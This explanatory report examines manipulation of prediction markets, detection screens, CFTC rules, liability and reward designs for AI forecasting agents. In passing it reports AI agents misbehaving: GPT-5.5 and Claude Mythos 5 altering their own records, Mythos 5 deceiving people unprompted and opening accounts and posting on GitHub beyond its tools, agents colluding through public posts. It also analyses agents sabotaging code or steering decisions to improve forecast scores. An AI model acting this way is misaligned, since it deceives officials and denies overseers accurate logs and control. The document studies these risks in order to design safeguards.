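They scored pairings instead of whole wallets because an insider may have inside information about only one event. For example, one wallet first bet on a US strike on Iran when the price implied a 17% chance, 71 minutes before the news broke on 28 February 2026. It made about $553,000.

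The screen flagged 210,718 pairings, 69.9% of which made money. A trader can win that often without special knowledge, because contracts bought at 74 cents should win about 74% of the time. Macey and Enriques report that prices implied 74.35% of the flagged positions would be on the winning side, and 75.03% were.

Pairings in the top two score tiers made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while those in the bottom two made $52.8 million less, which is evidence that the high scorers had a real advantage. But profit was one of the five signals used to calculate the scores, so the screen would also have given some lucky traders high scores.

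Trading data cannot show how a trader obtained an advantage. Macey and Enriques point out that people also beat the market through better models, faster analysis, lawfully acquired private information, or luck. Mitts calls the method "just a statistical screen" in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*. He and Ofir first described their estimate of $143 million in suspicious profits as a lower bound, but dropped that description in a later version of the study.

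The study's screen was also designed to find people who knew about an event in advance, not people who changed it. It could flag someone who had swayed a decision, but it can't distinguish that person from the other flagged traders.

### Different screens find different people

In another study that Macey and Enriques describe, Gómez-Cram and colleagues assessed whole accounts. They looked for suspicious timing, a willingness to buy at almost any price, and implausibly good records in markets prone to insider trading. The 967 accounts they flagged, out of about 1.72 million, made 1.3% of all profits. Many had opened days before the event and stopped trading afterwards.

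This kind of test needs a long record from an account to tell skill from luck, so it may miss someone who cheats once or an operator who uses a new wallet for each decision. Scoring single bets can catch one-off cheats, but it also flags more people who just made one good bet.

Both methods use profits, which nobody knows until settlement. By then the council has voted and the exchange has paid out. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes a third method that could in principle work while a market is still open, but the method applies to only a small share of Polymarket's new markets.

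The Anti-Corruption Data Collective uses a simpler test, looking for long-shot bets, which it defines as bets of at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the group found 152 suspicious wallets that had bet on military events, with an average win rate of 97.2% and profits of $8 million. Long shots should usually lose, but some of that win rate probably comes from how the group chose the wallets, because it was looking for ones that had made lucrative bets and then disappeared.

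Win rates are a particularly poor way to detect manipulation by software. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Della Vedova's study found that bots on Polymarket made money as a group while picking winners only about half the time. An agent's win rate, whether ordinary or high, therefore doesn't show whether it influenced the outcome.

Investigators also try to work out which accounts belong together, for example by checking whether the same source funded them. This is hard because other traders copy suspicious bets, buying the same contract at about the same time, as accomplices would. Landymore reports that when one wallet bet on US military action in Iran hours before the bombing began, two copycats followed with bets of $200,000 and $100,000.

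*ManiScope* (2026), a tool for examining cryptocurrency trades, lets users adjust how it groups accounts. It covers only trade-based manipulation, the kind that blockchain records show most directly. A bribe paid in cash or a persuasive email would not appear in those records.

Public records have helped outsiders find several suspicious trades. Macey and Enriques mention a blockchain analysis firm that identified the wallets in the Iran case and a software engineer who spotted bets on Google's unpublished search rankings. Mitts says a soldier charged over bets on the removal of Nicolás Maduro was easy to trace because he used a personal email address. Mitts calls that case an exception and thinks most informed trading is very difficult or impossible to detect.

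### Why most flagged traders may be innocent

Suppose 100,000 accounts trade on an exchange and 1 in 1,000 of them manipulates outcomes. A test catches 90% of the manipulators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other traders | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged accounts, or about 8%, belong to manipulators. The test rarely flags an honest trader, but honest traders outnumber manipulators 999 to 1. For half the flagged accounts to belong to manipulators, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,100 honest traders.

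An exchange could reasonably use such a test to choose which accounts to review. If it froze every flagged account, it would punish 11 honest traders for each manipulator.

A second, independent source of evidence helps a great deal. Suppose 90% of the flagged manipulators had written to a decider about the event, but only 1% of the flagged honest traders had. Keeping only the traders who had written leaves 81 manipulators and about 10 honest traders, so 89% of the remaining traders are manipulators. Another test based on trading data would probably help less, because a skilled honest trader whose profits look suspicious may also place bets of suspicious size.

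Nobody knows the error rates of screens on prediction markets, because there are too few proven cases to test them against. But even a screen that wrongly flagged only 1 in 2,000 of Polymarket's 1.72 million accounts would flag about 860 innocent ones, close to the 967 that Gómez-Cram and colleagues found.

### When nothing looks unusual

Some manipulation looks just like ordinary behaviour. Baseball pitchers often miss the strike zone, so one bad pitch of the kind described in the Cleveland indictment is very weak evidence of manipulation.

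Suppose an honest pitch is called a ball 35% of the time and a rigged one 95% of the time. If gamblers have rigged 1 pitch in 1,000, a ball raises the chance that the pitch was rigged from 0.1% to about 0.27%. Even five balls in a row, on pitches that were either all rigged or all honest, would raise it from 0.1% to only about 13%. Prosecutors in the real case had text messages as evidence, as well as the bets.

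It is hard to tell from a single council vote whether a trader influenced it, because members change their minds for many reasons. The timing of the bets may not help either, because an insider often has to trade quickly before the public learns the same information, while someone planning to change a vote may have bought contracts weeks earlier.

A persuasive agent can also have the same trading record as a good forecaster. If each buys contracts at 50 cents on 100 decisions and wins 60 of them, no one can tell from the trades alone which agent changed the decisions.

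Researchers could distinguish an agent that influences outcomes from one that only forecasts them by choosing the agent's positions at random. On 100 evenly balanced decisions, an agent that only forecasts would win about 50, however good its forecasts. An agent that won 60 would probably be influencing the results, since luck alone would produce at least 60 wins only about 3% of the time. An operator could run this test in a simulation before releasing an agent. It would not help in an investigation, because a regulator cannot choose a suspect's bets.

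### Methods from vote-buying investigations

Researchers and police who study vote buying have the same difficulty with acts that both sides want to hide.

A list experiment can estimate how common vote buying is without requiring anyone to admit experiencing it. Researchers give one group of voters a list of harmless campaign activities and ask how many they experienced, but not which ones. A second, randomly chosen group gets the same list with vote buying added. If the first group averages 1.80 activities and the second averages 1.95, about 15% of voters experienced vote buying. *Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias* (Gonzalez-Ocantos et al., 2012) used this method after Nicaragua's 2008 municipal elections and estimated that 24% of registered voters had received an offer, while only 2% said so when asked directly.

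Researchers could ask officials in many cities about offers for their votes in the same way. Officials could answer without knowing whether an offer came from a person or from software, but the survey then couldn't separate the two. It would also need a very large sample. With 500 officials in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one item, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, which is far too large to detect a scheme that reached 1% of them. The survey would estimate how common offers are but wouldn't identify who made them.

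Police can identify individual traders by following the money, as they did with the Kaohsiung man who bet on New Taipei's mayoral race. The same method could work well on an agent that pays council members from the wallet that holds its contracts. Investigators would need to learn who owns the wallet, perhaps from a cryptocurrency exchange that sent it money, and show that the payment was for a vote. If the agent only persuades people, investigators have no payment to follow.

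Informants are another source of evidence, and rewards like Taiwan's give them a reason to come forward. An agent doesn't need brokers who might inform on it, so the most likely informants are the people it approaches. They can report a bribe offer, but they have no reason to report a good argument unless they know that the sender has bet on their decision.

Whistleblower rewards also have to cover small cases. The CFTC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects, but only when the penalties exceed $1 million, so George Santos's settlement of about $35,000 would not have qualified.

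The agent might expose its operator, as GPT-5.5 did in one run of the startup simulation. This would help only if the agent had somewhere to send a report. Investigators would also have to check the report against other records, because language models can make false accusations.

### The CFTC's new reporting rule

On 23 November 2026 the CFTC approved a rule that will give it much better information about who trades on registered exchanges. Exchanges will have to submit a daily file with each trader's name, address, email, phone number, occupation and employer (Gayed, 2026, *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*). The file must also name anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest.

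Exchanges must separately report, by noon on the next business day, how each contract settled and which data source they used. Parts of the rule apply from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Exchanges have 12 months to start sending the identity files, so these may not arrive until late November 2027.

According to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*, the CFTC said when it proposed the rule that the identity data would help it detect insider trading and follow traders across exchanges that list similar contracts. In the stadium case, the employer field might show that a trader works for the council or the building contractor. The 10% field might reveal an operator who trades through someone else's account, if the account holder answers truthfully.

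None of these fields shows whether an AI agent runs the account or what the agent does away from the exchange, such as sending emails or paying council members. A file on an operator who has never met a council member might look ordinary even if the operator's agent had written to all five.

The rule also covers only registered exchanges. Polymarket's international exchange still lets people trade without giving their names, and most of the suspicious trades in these studies took place on Polymarket.

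### Identifiers and logs for AI agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines ways to make agents' activities easier to follow, including identifiers and activity logs. With an identifier, other people can see that they are dealing with an AI agent and perhaps who is responsible for it. A log records what the agent did.

If an exchange required an identifier with every order, it could tell which accounts agents were using. But the identifier would not link those agents to their emails unless messaging companies required it too. With both sets of records, an investigator could search for agents that had bet on a decision and written to the people making it. Payment firms could add a third set of records. Matching these records would make the second check in the base-rate example much easier, though writing to an official about something one has bet on does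 not by itself prove wrongdoing.

An operator could defeat the system by leaving out the identifier. Anyone can run open-source agents like OpenClaw on their own computer, and services can't easily tell whether a person or a program wrote an email. An operator could also place the bets by hand and use an agent only for the messages, or use two agents with different identifiers. To detect that two agents belong to the same operator, services would need to link each identifier to a verified operator.

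A complete log would be the most direct evidence of what an agent did. It could show that the agent checked its position, worked out which member was undecided and wrote to that member an hour later. It might also show whether the operator had ordered this, which the trades and emails cannot show.

The agent must not be able to edit the log, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos 5 both altered records in the cases described earlier. An outside company could store a copy that neither the agent nor its operator can change, but the company would then hold the private correspondence of many people who had done nothing wrong.

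## Rules on which contracts may be traded and by whom

If nobody can reliably prove that a trader changed a vote, one alternative is to ban bets on it. An exchange or regulator can refuse a risky contract before anyone trades it, or allow it and punish people who cheat. Most legal systems do some of both, and the main disagreement is about which contracts are dangerous enough to refuse.

### The insurance precedent

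In eighteenth-century Britain people could insure the lives of strangers, and some used these policies to bet on when public figures would die. The Life Assurance Act 1774 made a policy void unless the buyer had an interest in the insured person's life, a requirement lawyers call the insurable-interest doctrine. The Act also limited the payout to the value of that interest.

A life insurance beneficiary who would suffer a real loss from a death has little reason to cause it, while someone holding a policy on a stranger gains from the death and loses nothing. The law therefore refuses to recognise policies on strangers, instead of relying only on murder trials to prevent killings. Macey and Enriques want regulators to treat some event contracts the same way.

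Suppose a builder would lose $100,000 in profit if the council rejected the stadium, and holds 100,000 contracts that pay $1 each on rejection. The payout and the loss cancel out, so the builder has no financial reason to interfere. With 200,000 contracts, the builder would be $100,000 better off if the council rejected the stadium.

A rule that let people bet only to hedge their own losses would exclude most forecasters, whose trades make the price informative. Macey and Enriques therefore propose restricting contracts instead of traders. Exchanges and the CFTC would refuse corruption-prone contracts, particularly those on small details that a market participant can influence or control, and contracts that create severe incentives to do harm or disclose confidential information. People who lawfully know more than others could keep trading, and existing law would deal with those who betray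 a confidence.

It is hard to decide how much influence is too much. A presidential candidate can settle a contract on their own victory by dropping out of the race, but few people would call the election market corruption-prone for that reason. The insurance comparison is also imperfect, because a bet on a stranger's death helps almost nobody, while the price of a contract on a council vote may help local businesses plan.

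### The Policy Analysis Market

The United States had a version of this argument in 2003 over the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded on political and military developments in the Middle East. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding the project, and Robin Hanson helped design it. Sample contracts on the project's website included one on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat.

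In July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as a way to bet on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Critics feared that terrorists could profit from attacks they were planning, or use trades to mislead the authorities. Defenders replied that the stakes would be small, that terrorists could already bet far more in stock and oil markets, and that an attacker's trades would reveal useful information.

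The argument that stakes on political violence are small is weaker now, because a Polymarket trader made more than $400,000 betting on Nicolás Maduro's removal.

In its June 2026 proposal, the CFTC largely sides with the critics. It describes contracts on terrorism, assassination and war as "highly likely" to be against the public interest. In one of its examples, people planning an attack buy contracts that pay if no attack happens. They would lose that money when they struck, but their purchases might draw guards away from the target by making the market's estimate of the danger falsely low.

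### The case for punishing misconduct instead

Refusing to allow a contract stops honest traders as well as cheats and deprives the public of the forecast, while punishment after the fact affects only people who did something wrong. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with trading on classified information about a covert operation, the first American criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market, according to Macey and Enriques. A month later, they charged a Google engineer who had allegedly made about $1.2 million by trading on the company's unpublished search rankings.

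The CFTC argues that barring a popular contract is unlikely to end the trading and may push it to foreign exchanges with less supervision. Taiwan's ban on election betting did not stop its residents from using Polymarket. But this argument could apply to almost any popular contract, so a regulator that gave it much weight would rarely refuse one.

Another objection is that bans, especially on election contracts, restrict free speech, because a price on an election is information about public affairs and a trade expresses an opinion backed with money. Someone who takes this view might accept limits on stakes but not a complete ban. Supporters of a ban can reply that a contract also gives its holder a financial interest in the result, and that people can publish forecasts without trading. The free-speech argument is stronger for a national election than for a vote by five council members, because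 the national forecast matters to millions of people and no single trader can easily change the result.

Punishment also deters people only if they expect to get caught. In the earlier example, the stadium trader gains $55,000 after paying for the intervention. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $5.5 million to make the scheme unprofitable on average, whereas George Santos's settlement cost him about $35,000.

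The Army and Google cases both involve people who allegedly misused information that belonged to someone else. A stranger who bets on a council vote and then persuades a member to vote that way may not have betrayed anyone's confidence, which makes prosecution harder and blocking the bet in advance more attractive.

### What US exchanges may list

A US exchange can usually list a contract without waiting for approval if it certifies to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law. By law, the exchange must ensure that no contract it lists, including one on a council vote, is "readily susceptible to manipulation".

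A separate provision, the Special Rule, lets the CFTC block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC can add similar activities to this list. According to the law firm Cahill, the CFTC's 2011 regulation banned the five categories without defining them or requiring a decision about the public interest.

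The CFTC tried to use this power against Kalshi's election contracts in 2023 and lost in court. The court did not decide whether the contracts were against the public interest, and the agency dropped its appeal in May 2025 after the change of president, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A 2024 proposal would have kept an automatic ban on contracts in the listed categories. The CFTC withdrew it in February 2026 and proposed a case-by-case test in June.

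### The final rule of December 2026

The CFTC approved the new test on 4 December 2026. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, describes its two steps:

1. The CFTC asks whether the contract involves a listed activity. It does only if something that happens in that activity determines how the contract settles.
2. If so, the CFTC decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. Falling into a listed category is no longer enough for a ban.

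In the second step, the agency weighs benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and misuse of inside information. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that a review must begin within 10 days of listing and can last up to 90 days. Many contracts on a game or a council vote would settle before the review ended unless trading stopped in the meantime. Under the June proposal, the review would end if the CFTC did not rule against the contract, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

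The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, so in February 2027 at the earliest. It matters most for sport, which counts as gaming. According to figures in the rule that Gayed quotes, 1.55 million customer accounts traded about $6 billion of sports contracts in December 2025.

Some critics think the CFTC has given up too much authority. Before the rule was final, Shaw (2026) argued in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* that industry-friendly regulators were misapplying the law and limiting their own powers.

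### Contracts that one person can settle

In its June proposal, the CFTC considers sports contracts on a specific pitch, a referee's call or an athlete's injury likely to be against the public interest. It treats contracts on fights between players and on school sports similarly. For a single pitch or play, it reasons that one player or coach can determine the result and that traders have little insight to contribute.

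The proposal treats contracts on final scores and season-long statistics much more favorably, because many players contribute to the result. CoinLab reports that the final rule keeps the distinction between broad sports outcomes and individual in-game actions. In the profit formula, a contract on a whole game has a smaller *D*, the change in probability that one corrupt player can produce.

The CFTC also expects cheating over a whole game to show up in a player's performance, even in individual sports such as tennis. This is less convincing, because a tennis player can lose a match on purpose without anyone's help, and a deliberate loss looks much like an ordinary bad day.

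A contract on the stadium vote would probably escape this test. Voting on a stadium is not terrorism, war, gaming or a crime. Bribing a council member is a crime, but the contract settles on the vote, not the bribe, so under the new definition it does not "involve" unlawful activity. The same reasoning applies to a contract on which words a chief executive will say on an earnings call, even though the executive alone controls the result.

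The general duty not to list contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation still applies to both. A contract on a single word seems unlikely to meet that standard, since Brian Armstrong changed the results of several such contracts with one sentence. But the exchange is the first to judge whether a contract complies, and it earns fees from trading. The CFTC has also shown little opposition to contracts on official decisions. Its proposal describes contracts on whether a bill will become law or a tariff will be in force as useful protection for businesses.

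### Narrower tools

Exchanges can also reduce the incentive to interfere without refusing to list the contract. In the profit formula, *N* is the number of contracts a trader holds and *c* is the cost of intervening.

| Tool | Effect on the profit calculation | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Barring deciders and their staff | Removes the traders with the lowest *c* | Outsiders who pay or persuade them |
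| Position limits | Cap *N* | Extra accounts and many small markets |
| Longer settlement periods | Reduce *D* | Selling before settlement |
| Stronger settlement sources | Reduce the chance of a false result | Real changes to the decision |

### Barring deciders from trading

A ban on trading by council members and their staff would stop the people who can most easily change the vote from betting on it themselves. It would also prevent the collusion in Chakraborty and Das's model, where two voters coordinate through the price. In its June proposal, the CFTC counts such bans, along with identity checks and surveillance, in an exchange's favour when they keep out people likely to have inside information.

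Exchanges already discipline some traders. Mayer Brown reports that the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory in February 2026 after an exchange closed two cases against its own members for alleged trading on material non-public information. Exchanges must soon send the CFTC data on traders' employers, which should make a ban on trading by council staff easier to enforce.

Barring the people closest to a decision from trading on it often excludes the best-informed traders. Macey and Enriques would generally let lawfully informed people trade, since their trades make the price more accurate. But a mayor's aide who knows how the mayor will vote may also be able to change the mayor's mind, and a regulator can't easily let the aide trade on that knowledge without also letting the aide profit from that influence.

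The ban would have to cover any AI agent trading on a council member's behalf, whoever's name is on the account. It would not stop an outsider's agent from buying contracts and then writing to the council.

### Position limits

Suppose an exchange lets each trader hold at most 5,000 stadium contracts. An intervention that costs $5,000 and raises the chance of approval by 60 percentage points would then be worth only $3,000 to the trader, a loss of $2,000. The limit deters the intervention without anyone having to detect it.

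An AI agent that made interventions cheaper would weaken this protection. If the same change cost $50, a trader would need only 84 contracts to break even. A $50 campaign would probably have much less effect, but if it raised the chance of approval by five points, a trader at the limit would still gain $200 after costs. An agent that did this in 100 markets would make $20,000, ignoring penalties, without exceeding the limit in any of them.

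The limit should apply to the number of contracts, not the dollars spent. PredictIt, a US political prediction market, operated for years under CFTC conditions that let each trader invest up to $850 in contracts on any one outcome. At 30 cents each, $850 buys about 2,830 contracts, and raising the probability by 60 points is worth $1,700 to the trader. At 5 cents each, it buys 17,000 contracts, and the same increase is worth $10,200. Spending limits therefore give the least protection against someone who can make an unlikely event happen.

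Tight limits also discourage honest research. A trader who discovers that the stadium's real chance is 40% instead of 30% can expect to make only $500 from 5,000 contracts. Exchanges might therefore reserve the tightest limits for decisions that a few people control and allow larger positions on national elections.

An operator can also get around a limit by opening more accounts. Identity checks make this harder on registered exchanges, but not on Polymarket's international exchange.

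### Settlement rules

Averaging the bitcoin price over 60 seconds removed most of the profit from last-second trades on Polymarket. Averaging doesn't work for a single vote, but the contract can settle later. If the stadium contract paid out only after a three-month period for challenges, and someone discovered a forged report in July, the council could reverse its decision before anyone collected. But the delay would tie up honest traders' money, and a manipulator could still sell as soon as the first vote pushed the price up.

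The CFTC's proposal favours settlement criteria that are clear, objective and publicly verifiable, with a suitable way to resolve disputes. It notes that objective data leaves less room for someone to influence the result through a subjective judgement. A contract that depends on one reporter's description of a missile strike falls well short of this standard.

Requiring two independent sources to agree would make it harder for a trader to falsify the reported result. If a trader had a 20% chance of corrupting each source, the chance of corrupting both would be 4%. For streaming charts, the exchange could wait for corrections before paying out. But even a perfect source would record a bribed council vote for a stadium as an approval, because the council did approve it.

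### Who is liable when software trades

An AI agent cannot be fined or jailed, so liability has to fall on a person or firm. The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, covers intentional or reckless deception. When an operator orders an agent to deceive people, the agent is a tool, and the operator's instructions are evidence of intent.

Earlier cases about trading software followed this logic. In 2015 a US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing. Coscia had hired a programmer to write software that placed large orders and quickly cancelled them, and the programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. Prosecutors failed to convict Jitesh Thakkar, a programmer whose software another trader had used for spoofing. In 2019 a judge acquitted him of one charge, the jury could not agree on the others, and the government dropped the case.

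A language-model agent might deceive someone even though its operator asked only for profit, leaving no instruction to deceive and no code that describes the scheme. Prosecutors might argue that the operator was reckless to give such an agent a wallet and a messaging account without supervision. That argument becomes stronger as more cases like the Mythos 5 incident become public, because operators can no longer plausibly claim that the deception was unforeseeable. An operator who had tested the agent and limited its powers would be much harder to convict.

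Honest persuasion is a harder case. If an agent bets on approval and then sends council members accurate arguments for the stadium, it has deceived nobody, unless it hides its stake from someone entitled to know. Traditional price-manipulation law does not fit well either, because it requires an artificial price, and $1 is the correct payout if the council approves the stadium. The CFTC could still argue that a trader who secretly changes the outcome is manipulating the market, but its case against Santos also relied on misleading statements.

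### Britain and the European Union

British gambling law covers outcome manipulation better. Section 42 of the Gambling Act 2005 makes cheating at gambling a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, even if the cheat wins nothing. Cheating can include interfering with an event that people are betting on. The Gambling Commission can also void a bet that was substantially unfair, which takes away the profit even if nobody goes to prison. In 2025 it charged 15 people with cheating over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. They are accused of misusing inside information, not of trying to change the date.

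Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, regulators can treat trades that send false or misleading signals as manipulation without proving that the trader intended to mislead. This avoids some of the difficulty of finding intent in software. But the regulation covers financial instruments, and many bets on political decisions may instead fall under each country's gambling laws.

The EU's AI Act applies to the agent's messages, not its trades. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Because the aim isn't required, an operator could break the ban without ordering any deception. The ban might cover a forged engineering report sent to a council, but probably not an accurate email from an agent that had bet on the council's vote.

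## Designing AI agents and their rewards to remove the incentive

An operator who wants honest forecasts, and who could be liable if its agent manipulates events, can change how it rewards the agent or restrict what the agent can do. A well-chosen reward can remove the agent's reason to interfere with an event it forecasts. This rarely works if the agent also has a bet on the event, so restrictions matter more in that case.

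### A bonus for the good outcome

Suppose a software company asks an agent to forecast whether a product will ship on time, and the same agent writes some of the product's code. The company scores the forecast with the quadratic rule:

score = 1 − (*w* − *p*)²

Here *p* is the agent's forecast of the chance of shipping on time, and *w* is 1 if the product ships on time and 0 if it is late. A forecast of 20% scores 0.36 if the product is on time and 0.96 if it is late. After making that forecast, the agent scores higher if the product is late, and it could cause a delay by leaving a bug in the code.

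If the company adds 1 to the score whenever the product ships on time, the same forecast earns 1.36 for success and 0.96 for failure, so the agent prefers success. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so the agent still does best by reporting the probability it believes.

The bonus also has to deter an agent from sabotaging the product first and forecasting afterwards. Without the bonus, an agent that honestly reports a probability of success *p* expects to score 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 20%, this is 0.84, and making failure certain would raise it to 1. With the bonus, the expected score is 1 + *p*², so sabotage would lower it from 1.04 to 1. A bonus of 0.5 would be too small, because sabotage would still raise the expected score from 0.94 to 1.

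Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, work out which reward formulas are "principal-aligned", meaning that a forecaster never expects to gain by making things worse for the principal, the person or organisation paying for the forecast. They prove that under such a formula, an honest forecaster's expected reward must depend only on how well the principal expects to do, and must never fall as the principal's prospects improve.

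Principal alignment limits which predictions the principal can reward. If two causes of delay would cost the company the same amount, a principal-aligned formula can't reward the agent for predicting which one will occur. Shi and colleagues show that this restriction loosens when the principal's preferences are uncertain enough or the forecaster can do only certain kinds of harm. In those cases, adding a fixed bonus for each outcome can be enough to remove the incentive for harm from an ordinary scoring rule.

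### Why the bonus is expensive in a market

Hanson's automated market maker can reward many forecasters cheaply because it pays each one only for improving on the previous forecast. The sponsor's maximum loss therefore doesn't depend on how many people take part.

A principal-aligned scheme can cost the sponsor much more than an ordinary one. Shi and colleagues prove that if each of *n* forecasters must be able to gain at least *c* by forecasting carefully, the sponsor may owe *c* × *n*. This is because the scheme has to pay every forecaster well when the best outcome is certain, including those who add no information. With 500 forecasters and a gain of $100 each, the sponsor may owe $50,000, compared with $100 under the cheapest ordinary scheme.

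Shi and colleagues conclude that a principal-aligned market may be impractical if anyone can join, since people could sign up just to collect the subsidy. A company's internal market has a limited number of traders, so it could still work. The cost of the subsidy is also less of a problem when an operator trains an AI agent, because the reward is a number rather than money.

Deciding which outcome deserves the bonus is harder. Everyone at the software company may want the product to ship on time, but people disagree about whether the stadium should be approved. A bonus for approval would give the agent an incentive to lobby for it, and an operator holding contracts that pay out on approval might choose that bonus for this reason.

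Even without the bonus, an agent that can change the probability of an outcome has a reason to prefer some probabilities to others. This is true under squared error and any other formula that strictly rewards accuracy on a yes-or-no question.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the event it predicts, as in the earlier council example. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI gives a run a high probability, readers withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

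The paper calls a forecast honest if it matches the probability after people have reacted to it. In its example, the honest forecasts of a run are 10%, 60% and 90%. But under the paper's formula for how readers react, an agent scored by its squared error does best by instead forecasting a run with 100% certainty. The real chance of a run is then 94.6%, so the expected squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%.

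A different scoring formula can sometimes fix this. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, some formula makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the operator likes. But such a formula makes the stakes very uneven. It might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. An AI trained with it might forecast badly where the stakes are low.

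With three or more possible outcomes, no formula can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest. Even when a formula works, the agent prefers some honest forecasts to others. In the bank example, it would choose either the lowest or the highest honest forecast, and the choice would matter a great deal to the bank's customers.

Another option is to change how the agent learns. The operator can adjust each forecast towards the actual outcome without giving the agent credit for influencing that outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeating this can lead to an honest forecast, although which honest forecast it reaches may depend on the starting point. A prediction market of many small traders also ends up close to an honest forecast, but this result wouldn't apply to an agent with a large share of the money.

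### Making two advisers compete

An agent can also steer someone towards whichever option is easier to predict. Suppose the council will choose the option with the better chance of a budget surplus, and the real chances are 50% with the stadium and 25% without it. If the agent reports both chances honestly, the council builds the stadium, and the agent's expected squared error is 0.25.

If the agent instead claims that the chance with the stadium is only 20%, the council rejects the stadium. The agent's score then depends only on the honest 25% forecast, with an expected error of about 0.19. Nobody can check the false forecast, because the city never builds the stadium.

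Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, solves this problem by asking two agents for forecasts and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. A more predictable option improves both scores equally, so neither agent gains by steering the council towards it. In one version, the council believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If one agent falsely claims 20% for the stadium, the other can truthfully say 50%, and the council builds it. The dishonest agent's expected error is then 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the honest one.

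The contest has to be zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss. Hudson proves that no other formula that treats all outcomes alike can work for every decision-maker.

Hudson also tested the idea without people or real decisions, in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Neural networks trained only for accuracy learned to steer a simulated decision-maker towards predictable actions. Competitive training prevented this steering and reduced it in networks that had already learned it. One form of competitive training reduced it faster than training in which the forecasts could not affect the decision.

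A commenter on Hudson's earlier post, *Conditional prediction with zero-sum training*, thought a second adviser added only slightly more than one alone, because a decision-maker can already reward a single agent for naming the best option and saying how good it is. But this requires putting a value on every outcome, which Hudson says is often difficult. Five council members, for example, would first have to agree on those values.

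Competition might also discourage an adviser from leaving out something important. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), one agent sorts the possible outcomes into a few broad groups. A second agent earns a reward if splitting those groups further would change the decision, so the first agent loses by hiding a distinction that matters. A similar contest might expose a stadium summary that leaves out the strongest objection.

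### When the agent has a bet elsewhere

These methods assume that the agent wants only the reward it gets for its forecasts or advice. Hudson and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, but it does not hold for an agent that also has an outside bet.

Suppose one of the council's two advisers holds 1,000 contracts that pay $1 each if the council rejects the stadium. This adviser falsely claims that the chance of a surplus without the stadium is 60%. The council believes the more favourable forecast and rejects the stadium. If each point of score is worth $1,000, the lie costs the adviser about $123 on average, but its contracts pay $1,000.

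The council could raise the value of each point, but it would need to know roughly how much the adviser had bet. The software company would need to know this too, because offsetting a $1,000 bet on a late release would mean adding $1,000 to the bonus for shipping on time. Competition also fails if the same operator runs both advisers, because whatever one loses the other gains.

*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) separates two problems. Forecasters may influence a decision to increase their reward, and people who care about the decision may distort their forecasts to get their way. The paper solves the first problem by making the expected reward the same whichever option is chosen. But someone with a stake in the result may still accept a poor score to get the decision they want.

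Private messages and payments can give an agent a reason to manipulate the decision even without an outside bet. Suppose persuasion cuts the chance of approval from 30% to 10%. If both competing agents know about it, both forecast 10% and neither gains an advantage. But if one agent persuades in secret, it forecasts 10% while its rival still forecasts 30%, and it outscores the rival by 0.04 points on average. Hudson's proof avoids this problem by assuming that both agents have the same information.

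### Restricting what the agent can do

An agent that trades event contracts always has a stake in the outcome, so its operator has to rely on restrictions as well as rewards. Each one costs something, and an operator who wants to manipulate a decision can get around most of them:

| Restriction | What it blocks | What it costs | How a dishonest operator could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trading from messages and payments | The agent contacting or paying people whose decisions it has bet on | The agent can't interview people or buy data | Use a second agent or send messages by hand |
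| No bets on people the agent deals with | An assistant profiting from its own advice | Many markets become off limits | Trade through another account |
| Disclosure of bets when the agent speaks | Hidden financial interests | Other traders learn its positions | Leave out the disclosure or use a go-between |
| Spending caps | Large payments and positions | Some useful purchases and trades | Raise the cap or rely on persuasion |
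| Human approval | Actions the operator would not want | Time and attention | Approve everything |

Separation does the most to stop an agent that would interfere without being told to. But the operator has to do more than remove the email tool, because an agent with an unrestricted browser can open accounts and post messages, as Claude Mythos 5 did on GitHub. Separate agents can also cooperate through public posts, as some did in the same exercise.

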